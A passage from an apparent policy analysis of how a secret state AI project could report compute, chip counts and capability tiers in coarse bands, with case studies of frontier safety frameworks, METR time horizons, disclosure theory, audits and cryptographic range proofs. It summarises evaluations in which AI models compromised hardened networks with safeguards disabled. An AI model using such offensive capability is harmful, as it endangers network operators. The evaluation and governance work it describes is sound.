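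By the same method, the imagined project's chips would draw about 490 megawatts, split among three sites drawing roughly 305, 123 and 65 megawatts. Analysts who found the largest site might estimate that it holds 150,000 to 290,000 chips. That range is narrower than even the √10 band for the site, so they would learn nothing new about its size from the published band. But they could easily overlook the smallest site, because Epoch AI acknowledges that its list may be missing many data centers below 100 megawatts. As of December 3, 2026, the list covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

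Outsiders also struggle to tell who uses a site. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google Omaha but labels this speculative. An official figure for a secret project might be most valuable for showing that the chips belong to the project, since anyone could already see the buildings.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025. The top of each 90% interval is between 1.3 and 2.7 times the bottom. If the companies had published tenfold bands of 100,000 to 1 million and 1 million to 10 million H100-equivalents, the bands would have narrowed only two of the five estimates, Anthropic's (842,000 to 1,717,000) and Meta's (606,000 to 1,638,000), by showing whether each was above or below 1 million.

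A government project would probably be harder to estimate than these companies, because Epoch AI relies partly on their financial filings and their statements about electrical power, and an intelligence agency publishes neither. Sales records can also mislead, since a government could hide its purchases by buying through intermediaries. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade data consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Outsiders can still detect remote sites, though. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia at about 105,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center.

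### One run or all experiments

A project's band can depend on whether "training compute" means its largest run or all its training in a year. At 40% of their 16-bit peak speed, 340,000 H100s could finish the largest run in about 52 days. If they trained models at that speed all year, they would perform about 4.2 × 10²⁷ operations, seven times as many as in the largest run. The project would report 1–10 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its largest run and 1–10 × 10²⁷ FLOP for all its training that year.

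Reporting only the largest run can leave out most of a project's research compute. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A yearly total would include those experiments and would be harder to manipulate by splitting one run into two.

In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving its roughly one billion users. A secret project with few users could use nearly all its chips for research, so 340,000 chips there might support as much research as 680,000 at a company like OpenAI.

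The boundary between training and use is also becoming less clear. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* discusses iterated distillation and amplification, a method in which developers let a model work on problems for a long time and then train a new model to produce the same answers quickly. Because the first step looks like use, a rule that counted only the training step could miss much of the compute behind the new model. The EU's rules deal with part of this problem by counting the compute a developer uses to generate private training data.

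### Counting unlike chips

A chip count also depends on whether it includes chips the project uses but doesn't own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the project would hire companies to develop its AI, so a government could truthfully report that it owned no AI chips. The better rule is to count every chip used for the project, whoever owns it. Shared chips would have to count in proportion to the time the project has them, which is difficult to work out even for companies. Epoch AI's wide range for Google DeepMind, from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, reflects uncertainty about how Google divides its computers between its AI lab and everything else.

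Chips also differ greatly in speed. Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by adding up their peak speeds for 8-bit calculations and dividing by the speed of one H100, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. In Epoch AI's data on chip production, 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100s count as about 46,554 H100s. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

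| If the 340,000 chips were all | H100-equivalents | Band of ratio √10 |
|---|---|---|
| A100s | about 107,000 | 100,000–316,227 |
| H100s | 340,000 | 316,228–999,999 |
| Google chips from the late 2026 shipments | about 850,000 | 316,228–999,999 |

Two projects with the same chip count can therefore differ eightfold in computing power. Chip counts can also understate growth. The number of chips Broadcom shipped rose by 65% over one quarter, while their total computing power doubled, so a project that replaced old chips with new ones could increase its computing power quickly without reporting more chips.

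H100-equivalents fix most of this, but they measure peak arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. Running AI agents depends more on memory and on communication between chips. By an Epoch AI index that includes those factors, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. For a project that mainly runs agents, even an accurate count in H100-equivalents would understate growth in capacity.

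### Staying just under an edge

Any band gives its publisher a reason to stay just below the top, as the 200-tonne line does for chemical plants. Suppose the project plans a run of 1.05 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If it cut the run by 5%, it could stay in its previous band, below 10²⁷, and lose only about 11 days of ordinary growth in compute. It could avoid even that cut if it could label the last part of the run as something else. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, a later phase of training that adapts a finished model, separately from the main figure. A project that followed this convention could use 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the first phase and 3 × 10²⁶ for the second, and keep its main figure below 10²⁷.

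Counting all the compute behind a model, including fine-tuning and the training of any earlier model it was built on, would keep the project from evading the rule by splitting up the training. The project could still stop at 9.9 × 10²⁶ operations, but then the rule would have made the run slightly smaller, which the public might not mind.

### Publishing shares instead of totals

A government unwilling to reveal its total compute could publish the percentage that goes to each use, such as safety research or military work. This would fit Forethought's request for information on what people use AI for. A share can't exceed 100%, so it can't keep growing fivefold a year, and a rival can't calculate the project's size from it alone.

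Suppose the imagined project uses 8% of its chips for safety research and 22% for military work. It publishes these shares as 3–10% and 10–30%, and its total as 100,000–999,999 chips. Readers could work out only that safety research has between 3,000 and 100,000 chips. The uncertainty in the share multiplies the uncertainty in the total, so publishing both reveals little about the size of either program.

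The secrecy would fail if someone published the figure for one of the parts. For example, if a defense budget showed that military AI work used 75,000 chips, readers could use the 10–30% share to calculate that the project had between 250,000 and 750,000 in total, which would cut the uncertainty from a factor of ten to a factor of three.

Fixed-width bands suit shares better than totals, because a share can't exceed 100% but a total can keep growing. If the project expands from 340,000 to 850,000 chips in a year while safety research grows only from 27,200 to 34,000, the safety share falls from 8% to 4% but stays in the 3–10% range. Bands five percentage points wide would show a move from 5–10% to 0–5%. The government would also need to say whether the share is of all compute or only of research compute. If half the chips serve users, 8% of the whole project's compute is 16% of its research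 compute.

Agreeing on how to categorize compute would be harder. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a government under pressure could label all of that work "safety". It could also understate its military compute. One large training run may produce a model that both the tax office and the air force use, and officials could class all of that compute as civilian. A rule would have to put general training in its own category or divide its compute according to how the model is later used.

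A project that reports only shares could also grow a hundredfold while reporting 8% for safety every year, and legislators would never learn of the growth, which they most need to know about. A small share also doesn't imply a small risk. One percent of 340,000 chips is 3,400, and the people Forethought worries about might need far fewer to plan a coup or give a military system a hidden loyalty.

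## Capability tiers as coarse reports, 2023 to 2026

Compute and chip counts measure what goes into an AI project. Since 2023, AI companies have also reported what their models can do by assigning them to capability tiers, named levels of dangerous ability such as "High" or "Critical".

Like a numerical band, a capability tier covers a range of cases and hides where a model falls within it. But tiers only rank models, so readers know that a "Critical" model could do more harm than a "High" one but not how much more, and they can't calculate a growth rate. Developers also define the boundaries in words and usually decide for themselves which tier a model belongs in, whereas a company with 497 national security demands can't choose whether it falls in the 0 to 499 band.

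### Three companies' tiers

OpenAI (2023) published its first framework that December, with four tiers: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only the top two and applies them to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a new kind of danger.

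A review on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, defended the two lower tiers because they had helped readers place models on a scale. By 2025 they no longer distinguished new models, since any capable model would be at least Medium. But with only two thresholds left, the public has fewer chances to see a model cross one.

OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

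- Using tools but no human help, the model can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened real-world critical systems. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.
- Given only a broad goal, the model can devise new strategies for cyberattacks on hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

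Neither condition contains a number, so people can disagree about how many systems are "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be. OpenAI does use a number for AI research, where one way for a model to reach Critical is to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, matched levels of capability with required protections called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not put these protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moves its notes on AI Safety Levels to an appendix and provides for Risk Reports, which the company can redact, but still sets thresholds for particular dangers.

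Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further protections. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but found that the company still relied on internal judgment and had limited accountability to outsiders.

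| Company | First version | Latest version | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025, under revision in August 2026 | High and Critical, in three areas |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | July 2026 | thresholds for particular dangers |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | April 2026 | Critical Capability Levels, plus Tracked Capability Levels in some areas |

Other developers have their own thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies. A reader can't rank two companies by their tiers unless both define the tiers the same way.

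The thresholds between tiers also change. Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and Anthropic revised one of its weapons thresholds in the May version. When a company changes a definition, a model can cross a threshold without becoming more capable. A record of tiers over time therefore needs the policy version beside each entry, just as readers can make sense of Apple's surveillance figures only if they know when Apple changed what it counted.

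OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The group considers test scores and applies "holistic judgment" to the rest of the evidence. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, with oversight from a board committee.

### OpenAI's first Critical models

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first at that level. OpenAI had released its first model with a High cyber rating only that February.

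In expert tests, Astra broke through a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded that the model could do this across many well-protected systems, but the published examples cover too few systems for readers to judge whether "many" is accurate.

The word "hardened" caused more trouble. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model, found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two companies may have tested different systems or set different standards for hardening. A numerical boundary would not have prevented every disagreement, but it would have given both companies the same number to discuss.

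The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, later provided stronger evidence. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

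| Model | OpenAI's cyber rating | Networks compromised | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In this test, the line between High and Critical separated a model that always failed from two that always succeeded. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI's results therefore don't show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

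Both Astra models were rated Critical, so the tier didn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor and cost about 60% less. Critical is the top tier and, like the EU's range for "more than 10 trillion" training tokens, has no upper limit. The rating will stay the same however much OpenAI's later models improve at hacking, unless the company adds another tier.

The rating also poorly predicted what OpenAI would do next. Its 2025 framework called for halting development of Critical models until the company had specified adequate protections. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its safeguards and then judged them good enough for release. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that the rewrite was still in progress.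 The two conditions OpenAI applied to Astra in September match those of 2025.

### Crossing a threshold before a model does

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research applies if the acceleration is either observed or expected. In its amended S-1 of November 10, 2026, a filing companies make with US regulators before selling shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

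| Announcement | What the developer knew |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 7: Astra's cyber ability | it could not rule out Critical |
| OpenAI, September 1: Astra's cyber ability | it believed Astra was Critical, based on tests |
| Anthropic, November 10: accelerated research | it expected future models to speed up progress enough |

Only OpenAI's September announcement was a finding that an existing model had the ability in question, though a headline could describe all three as a company reaching its most serious level of danger. Anthropic's approach is sensible for planning, because a company that waits for proof may have too little time to prepare. But it works badly as a report. Under the same rule, a company could report 500–999 surveillance demands because it expected to receive that many next year.

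Five days before the filing, METR published a number for the same kind of acceleration in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up, with some uncertainty, to AI's help with the research.

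"About twice" is more informative than a report that a threshold was crossed, because readers can compare it with other rates. It is well below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's definition of Critical, although OpenAI measures from a different starting point. Anthropic could therefore be above its own threshold but below OpenAI's.

But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't tell how precise METR's rough estimate is. METR might have seen evidence that made a twofold speed-up nearly certain, or evidence that was also compatible with a speed-up of 1.5 or three times. Publishing a range for the estimate would have helped without revealing the underlying research methods. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so the public would have been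 left with a lower estimate if METR had not seen the internal data.

### The cryptography disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a secret capability without using a tier or a number. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. Eight companies endorsed the government's advice that day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They mentioned no discovery, so readers could not tell which of the eight, if any, had found something. Readers might reasonably have guessed that someone had built a better quantum computer.

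Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed in a statement on Anthropic's website that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses (Anthropic, 2026).

| Question | What the companies disclosed | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | researchers at each company, separately | which models they used |
| When? | "in recent months" | the exact dates |
| What is weak? | the mathematics of "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" | the names of the algorithms |
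| How serious is it? | no immediate threat to the public | how much cheaper an attack becomes |
| What should others do? | move to post-quantum standards | – |

The US government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, 2026).

Outsiders could narrow down the location of the weakness because the companies recommended post-quantum standards as the remedy. Those standards replace current methods for exchanging keys and signing messages, which mostly depend on factoring large numbers, as RSA does, or on the discrete logarithm problem, as elliptic-curve cryptography does. The weakness was probably in one of these two groups.

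The *Financial Times* then reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a version of RSA common in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026). The price of Bitcoin, which uses elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply. Traders may have concluded that the findings affected elliptic curves instead, but neither company has confirmed this. An attack can also weaken RSA-2048 without breaking it.

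Anthropic and OpenAI denied that the NSA's warning was linked to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. Several post-quantum standards use lattices, so without the denial, readers might have decided that the new standards were unsafe and delayed adopting them. When a vague disclosure is likely to mislead people into doing the wrong thing, ruling out a false explanation can be worth revealing a little more information.

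The most useful fact for a rival may be that two companies made their discoveries separately. That suggests a third developer with similarly capable models could find such weaknesses too. The companies themselves noted that American labs are "not the only research labs". They withheld the dates, which made it harder for a rival to work out how far behind it was.

The companies also disclosed that they now expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now as originally intended. Other organizations can compare that date with their own plans, but they can't tell from it when an attack will become practical, since the companies may simply be cautious.

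A cyber tier would have revealed much less. OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical, its highest rating, in September, so a later OpenAI model that could also find weaknesses in internet cryptography would receive the same rating.

### Time horizons as numerical bands

METR's time horizon has no maximum, so it avoids the problem of an open top tier. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported on November 20, 2026, that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

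A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months crosses a band of ratio 10 in 12 months and a band of ratio √10 in six months. Training compute takes about 17 months to cross a band of ratio 10.

| Band | Length of task for a person working 40 hours a week | When the best public models would enter it |
|---|---|---|
| 10–100 hours | just over a day to two and a half weeks | already there |
| 100–1,000 hours | two and a half weeks to about six months | June 2027 |
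| 1,000–10,000 hours | about six months to five years | June 2028 |

The dates assume that the current pace continues. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and took 20 months to reach 27 hours, doubling every 4.2 months on average. At that slower pace, a band of ratio 10 would last 14 months, though METR's new tasks make the two figures hard to compare exactly.

Tenfold bands would often hide which of two developers was ahead. In a test of attacks on a weakly defended network, AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. If the leading developer were also seven months ahead on time horizons, its horizon would be almost four times as long as the other's, but the two would still report the same band about 40% of the time.

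A tester placing a model in a band mainly needs tasks close to the band's edges. To find out whether a model's horizon exceeds 100 hours, the tester can give it 20 tasks that take people about 100 hours each. But with only 20 tasks, a model that really completes 60% of such tasks would complete 10 or fewer about a quarter of the time, and the tester would wrongly put it in the lower band. The higher edges are also expensive to test, because someone has to find out how long people take on tasks that last months.

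Any test can also underestimate a model, since better tools or instructions may bring out more ability later. OpenAI's framework treats a single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Britain can count its warheads and truthfully promise no more than 260, but no developer can be as sure that a model's horizon is no more than 100 hours. The top of a horizon band is therefore an estimate, even if the publisher is honest.

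A horizon also measures only performance on the tasks in the test. A model with a 27-hour horizon on software tasks might be useless for making a biological weapon, or it might be very dangerous. A tier defined in words is more informative about that risk than a number.

### What a state project could publish

Suppose a secret state project reports its time horizon in bands whose upper limit is ten times the lower, while the best public models have a horizon of 27 hours. If the project reports 10–100 hours, it could be anywhere from five months behind the public models to seven months ahead. If it reports 100–1,000 hours, it must be between 7 and 19 months ahead. Legislators would then know that the government had AI well beyond anything their constituents could use. Rival governments would know this too, and that might be enough to make them speed up.

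Delaying publication would help, but capability grows so fast that long delays make the figures nearly useless. The horizon grows about threefold in six months, and would grow about 30-fold in 540 days, the delay Congress chose for surveillance of a new service. A six-month delay seems a better compromise, as long as legislators with clearance receive the current figure.

Tiers are riskier to publish because each one describes a particular ability. A rival that learned the project had reached Critical in cybersecurity would know to look for flaws in its own hardened systems, and might find the ones the project meant to use. It would also learn that such a model was possible and roughly when the project had built one. The government could instead announce that a model had reached Critical in at least one area without naming it, much as the combined surveillance totals hide whether a company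 received orders for content. A rival would learn less about where to defend itself, but the public would not know whether to worry about cyberattacks or disease.

The tier in each area is more useful to legislators than a horizon band. If a tier requires specific protections, legislators can ask whether those protections are in place without judging the model's danger themselves. But the government would have to specify whether each rating came from tests, an inability to rule out the danger, or a forecast. Otherwise, legislators might mistake an expected ability for an existing one.

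The project would also need tiers that it could not redefine whenever a model approached the boundary of one. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, calls for federal agencies to set common hazard levels for AI, modeled on those for nuclear facilities and disease laboratories. It says AI has "no common measuring stick" because developers write their own standards. Common levels would let legislators compare a secret project with private companies. But a government running its own AI project would be writing the scale used to rate that project, so legislators would have good reason to put the definitions into law before the project's first report.

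## Whether a banded figure can be believed

Writing tier definitions into law would stop a government from moving the boundaries, but not from reporting a false figure. A reader who can't see the exact number can't directly check a band. Google's wrong band for early 2013 stood until the company itself corrected it in 2017.

Wide bands give a government fewer occasions to lie, but they make some lies harder to catch. Suppose a government wants its project to look smaller and reports chips in bands whose top is ten times the bottom. With 340,000 chips, it would have to hide more than 240,000 to reach the 10,000–99,999 band, and analysts with satellite images might notice. With 110,000 chips, it would have to hide only 10,001. An outside estimate of 110,000, accurate to within a factor of 1.4, would give a range of about 79,000 to 154,000, which overlaps the false band. If the government had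 to give an exact figure and claimed 60,000, the same estimate would cast doubt on it.

### What an unchecked report can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a sender who knows a number and a receiver who must act on the sender's report. The sender faces no penalty for lying, and the receiver can't check the report. They proved that if the two want different things, the sender can credibly convey only which of several intervals contains the number. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired an error in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

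*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) includes an example on a scale from 0 to 1, which can be restated in chips. Suppose a project has up to 1 million chips, and legislators consider every number in that range equally likely. They will set oversight to match their best estimate. The government wants some oversight too, but only as much as a project with 100,000 fewer chips would get.

Exact reports would fail. If legislators believed them, a government with 500,000 chips would report 400,000. Legislators would learn to add 100,000, the government would subtract more, and legislators could no longer infer the true number from the reports.

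A report that uses two bands, 0–700,000 and 700,000–1 million chips, can be believed. Legislators who believe it will estimate the midpoint of the reported band, either 350,000 or 850,000. A government with 800,000 chips would like them to estimate 700,000. Reporting the true band leads to an estimate 150,000 above that target, while reporting the false one leads to an estimate 350,000 below it, so the government does better by telling the truth. It has no reason to lie because, with only two bands, it cannot understate its count by a small amount.

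As the two sides' interests diverge, fewer bands remain credible:

| How far below the truth the government wants the estimate | Most bands it can credibly use | The bands |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | from 0–263,000 up to 977,000–1 million |
| 50,000 | 3 | 0–533,000, 533,000–867,000, 867,000–1 million |
| 100,000 | 2 | 0–700,000, 700,000–1 million |
| 250,000 or more | 1 | 0–1 million, which conveys nothing |

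The lowest band is always the widest, because legislators have the most reason to doubt a low figure from a government that wants to look small. Proportional bands are narrowest at the bottom. They would suit a government that wanted to exaggerate its strength, because its high figures would be the doubtful ones.

Blume and colleagues also found that random errors can make communication more informative. In their example, replacing one message in 126 with a random one makes three bands credible instead of two and cuts the receiver's average squared error by about 3%. A government could do the same by occasionally publishing a random band, but it would have an excuse for every false report that someone caught.

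### A state that is ordered to report

An order to report changes one of the model's main assumptions if it comes with an audit and a penalty. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studied senders who lose more by telling bigger lies. Almost all of them still distort the truth somewhat, and receivers expect this and correct for it. As the losses from lying grow, the reports come close to the truth. An order without an audit leaves the government in roughly the same position as Crawford and Sobel's sender.

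Kartik also considers senders who may give a range instead of an exact number. In the outcome he describes, the receiver treats a range as if the sender had admitted to the least flattering number in it. Suppose a government wants its count to look small and is free to publish the exact figure. If it published "100,000–999,999" instead, readers would assume 999,999. A law that fixes the bands in advance protects an honest government from this suspicion, because the government no longer chooses their width.

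The models also assume a single listener who knows what the speaker wants, and these assumptions fit a state less well. A secret project's figures would reach legislators and rival governments at the same time, and the government might want to look small to legislators and strong to rivals. Legislators might not know which motive was stronger, or even whether to correct the figures up or down.

### When coarse grades draw in the silent

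Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) give a different reason for bands in *Coarse Grades*, a study of voluntary certificates such as labels for environmentally friendly products. They found that a certifier who wants to inform the public as fully as possible should never give everyone an exact grade, because exact grades discourage mediocre companies from applying, and the public then learns very little about them.

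In the paper's simplest example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and applying costs every company the same amount, say 0.4 in the same units as quality. If applicants receive exact grades, a company of quality 0.6 would get 0.2 from applying, after the cost. It would get 0.4 from staying silent, because the public would assume it had the average quality of companies that don't apply, so it doesn't apply. If applicants are only told whether they passed a mark of 0.5, the public would assume the company had the average quality of those that passed, 0.75. Applying would then be worth 0.35 after the cost, compared with 0.25 for staying silent, so the company applies.

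The table also includes an "honors" scheme, which gives the weaker successful applicants a plain pass and the stronger ones an exact grade. The error is the average squared difference between a company's quality and the public's estimate of it.

| Scheme | Who applies at a cost of 0.4 | Error at a cost of 0.4 | Error at a cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grades | top 20% | 0.043 | 0.0007 |
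| Pass or fail | top 50% | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Honors | top 60% | 0.011 | 0.0002 |

When applying is cheap, exact grades are far better than a pass mark, because nearly everyone applies anyway.

This argument may apply to the American surveillance reports, which are voluntary, since a company embarrassed by its exact count might still publish 0–499. It may also apply to the plutonium guidelines, which nine countries chose to adopt. But it doesn't support coarse figures when a state must report. Harbaugh and Rasmusen expect finer grades where reporting is compulsory, and their data on environmental labels in OECD countries fit this. Only 5 of 174 voluntary labels used exact grades or more than a few levels, compared with all five compulsory ones.

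A legal order doesn't guarantee a report, though. The Trump administration let the 2018 deadline for air-strike figures pass. If a government is likely to ignore a demand for exact numbers but would obey a demand for bands, the public could still learn more from the bands.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen also assume that the certifier measures quality perfectly. A government that reports on itself has no such certifier unless the law provides one.

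### Inspectors who see the exact number

The most direct check is to show the exact figure to someone with a security clearance, who then tells the public only whether the band is right. Confirming the band reveals nothing more about the number. An inspector general (a watchdog inside a government department), outside auditors or a committee of legislators could do this.

A review of the FBI's NSL counts shows that such checks can find underreporting. Congress ordered the review in 2006. The next year Fine, then the Justice Department's inspector general, told legislators in *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Requests* that his office had examined how often the FBI used the letters. JURIST's *DOJ review criticizes FBI underreporting of national security letters* (2007) reported officials as saying that poor record-keeping had led the FBI to underreport its use by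 about 20%.

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General later examined the years 2007 to 2009 in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2014). It found that the FBI's itemized records showed 2,894 more requests for 2008 than the FBI had reported to Congress, and 2,231 more for 2009. The emptywheel blog post *Working thread NSL IG report* (2014) puts the shortfall at up to 6.8% and quotes the FBI's reply that complete accuracy would create "an undue burden without providing corresponding benefits". The public learned of the 2009 error about five years later.

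Wide bands would often have been right despite these mistakes. If counts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across a tenfold band, a 20% undercount puts the figure in the wrong band only about 10% of the time, and a 6.8% undercount about 3% of the time. An auditor who certified only the band could therefore approve a figure based on poor records, so the certificate should also cover how the agency counted.

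An exact official count can also omit a whole category. The government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives the number of FBI searches for Americans' communications in Section 702 data as 119,383 in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. But Just Security's *Truth behind Section 702 query statistics* points out that the FBI did not track searches made with an "advanced filter function", which let agents identify people in contact with a foreign target and read their communications. The true totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown.

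Congress had ordered an inspector general's review of these searches too. The review found that changes by the FBI and Congress had "significantly reduced" the number of searches that broke the rules, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025). Even if that finding is correct, the total may still be uncertain.

To find omissions, an auditor has to start with physical objects and check them against the records. At a chip site, the auditor would choose racks on the floor and check whether each one is in the inventory. If 5% of the racks are missing from the inventory, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Choosing entries from the inventory and looking for the matching racks would never reveal racks that were left out of it. Neither method would find racks in a building that nobody told the auditor about.

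Auditors also need a way to object without revealing the secret. A legislator who knows a band is false can't legally publish the true number. A law could require the government to print "not certified" beside any band the auditors refuse to approve, which would warn the public and disclose nothing else.

### Proving that a hidden number is in a band

Cryptography can replace part of this trust. The government first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes a number without revealing it, and then a range proof that the number lies within the band. For 340,000 chips and a band of 100,000–999,999, one method works like this:

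1. The government chooses a long random number *r* and combines it with the chip count *x* to publish *C* = *g*ˣ × *h*ʳ. Here *g* and *h* are public values, and the arithmetic wraps around at a very large number, as hours do on a clock.
2. Anyone can divide *C* by *g* raised to the power 100,000. The result is a commitment to *x* − 100,000, which is 240,000. A similar step gives a commitment to 999,999 − *x*, which is 659,999.
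3. The government proves that neither difference is negative. It writes each one as 20 binary digits, commits to every digit, and proves that each is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the difference. The proof doesn't reveal the digits.
4. Anyone can check the proof using only the published values.

If the project had 99,999 chips, the first difference would be −1. Wraparound arithmetic turns that into a number far too large to fit into 20 binary digits, so the proof would fail.

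The random number makes every possible count fit the published code equally well, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal the count. Without it, a rival could compute the code for each of the 900,000 numbers in the band and see which one matched.

The protection against cheating is weaker. It depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard to solve, and a government that could solve it could claim that its commitment contained any number. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 may concern this problem. A secret AI project could be the first to find such a weakness, and its government could then forge proofs about the project's size.

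### A system for sealed surveillance orders

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed and tested a system of this kind for court orders that let US police get people's data from technology companies. Courts often seal these orders, so the public can't see them.

Everyone involved posts to a public ledger whose entries nobody can delete. A judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it and the date the seal expires. The police agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a proof that the request matches an order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. When the seal expires, the judge can reveal the order, and the commitment shows that nobody has altered it.

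The courts can also publish totals without telling each other their own figures. Each judge splits a number into random-looking shares and sends one to each court. For example, with three courts and arithmetic that wraps around at 100, a judge with 7 orders could send 52, 81 and 74, which add up to 207, or 7 after wrapping. A judge with 12 orders could send 33, 40 and 39. The courts add the shares they received, getting 85, 121 and 113. These add up to 319, or 19 after wrapping, which is the correct total, and no court has seen either judge's number. The real design uses the twelve regional appeals courts, and the judges' figures stay secret as long as at least one court's server remains secure.

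| Task | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Adding figures from 1,000 judges through twelve courts | under 20 seconds |
| Adding figures from 300 judges who all compute together | nearly 8 minutes |
| Creating a proof | a few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking a proof | a few thousandths of a second to about a third of a second |
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes |

These speeds are more than fast enough for a report that appears once or twice a year. But Frankle and colleagues simulated the courts on a single computer with random data, and the 20 seconds do not include the time to collect the judges' shares. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge whose proposals inspired the work, called it a "proof of concept" in a statement from MIT CSAIL (2018), the laboratory that produced the work.

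The system can also count how many figures exceed a limit, such as how many courts issued more than ten orders for Google's data. This kind of count is slower and took tens of minutes in the larger tests. Governments could use it to publish how many companies fall in each band without showing which ones. Frankle and colleagues did not build range proofs but named "less-than" comparisons as a possible extension.

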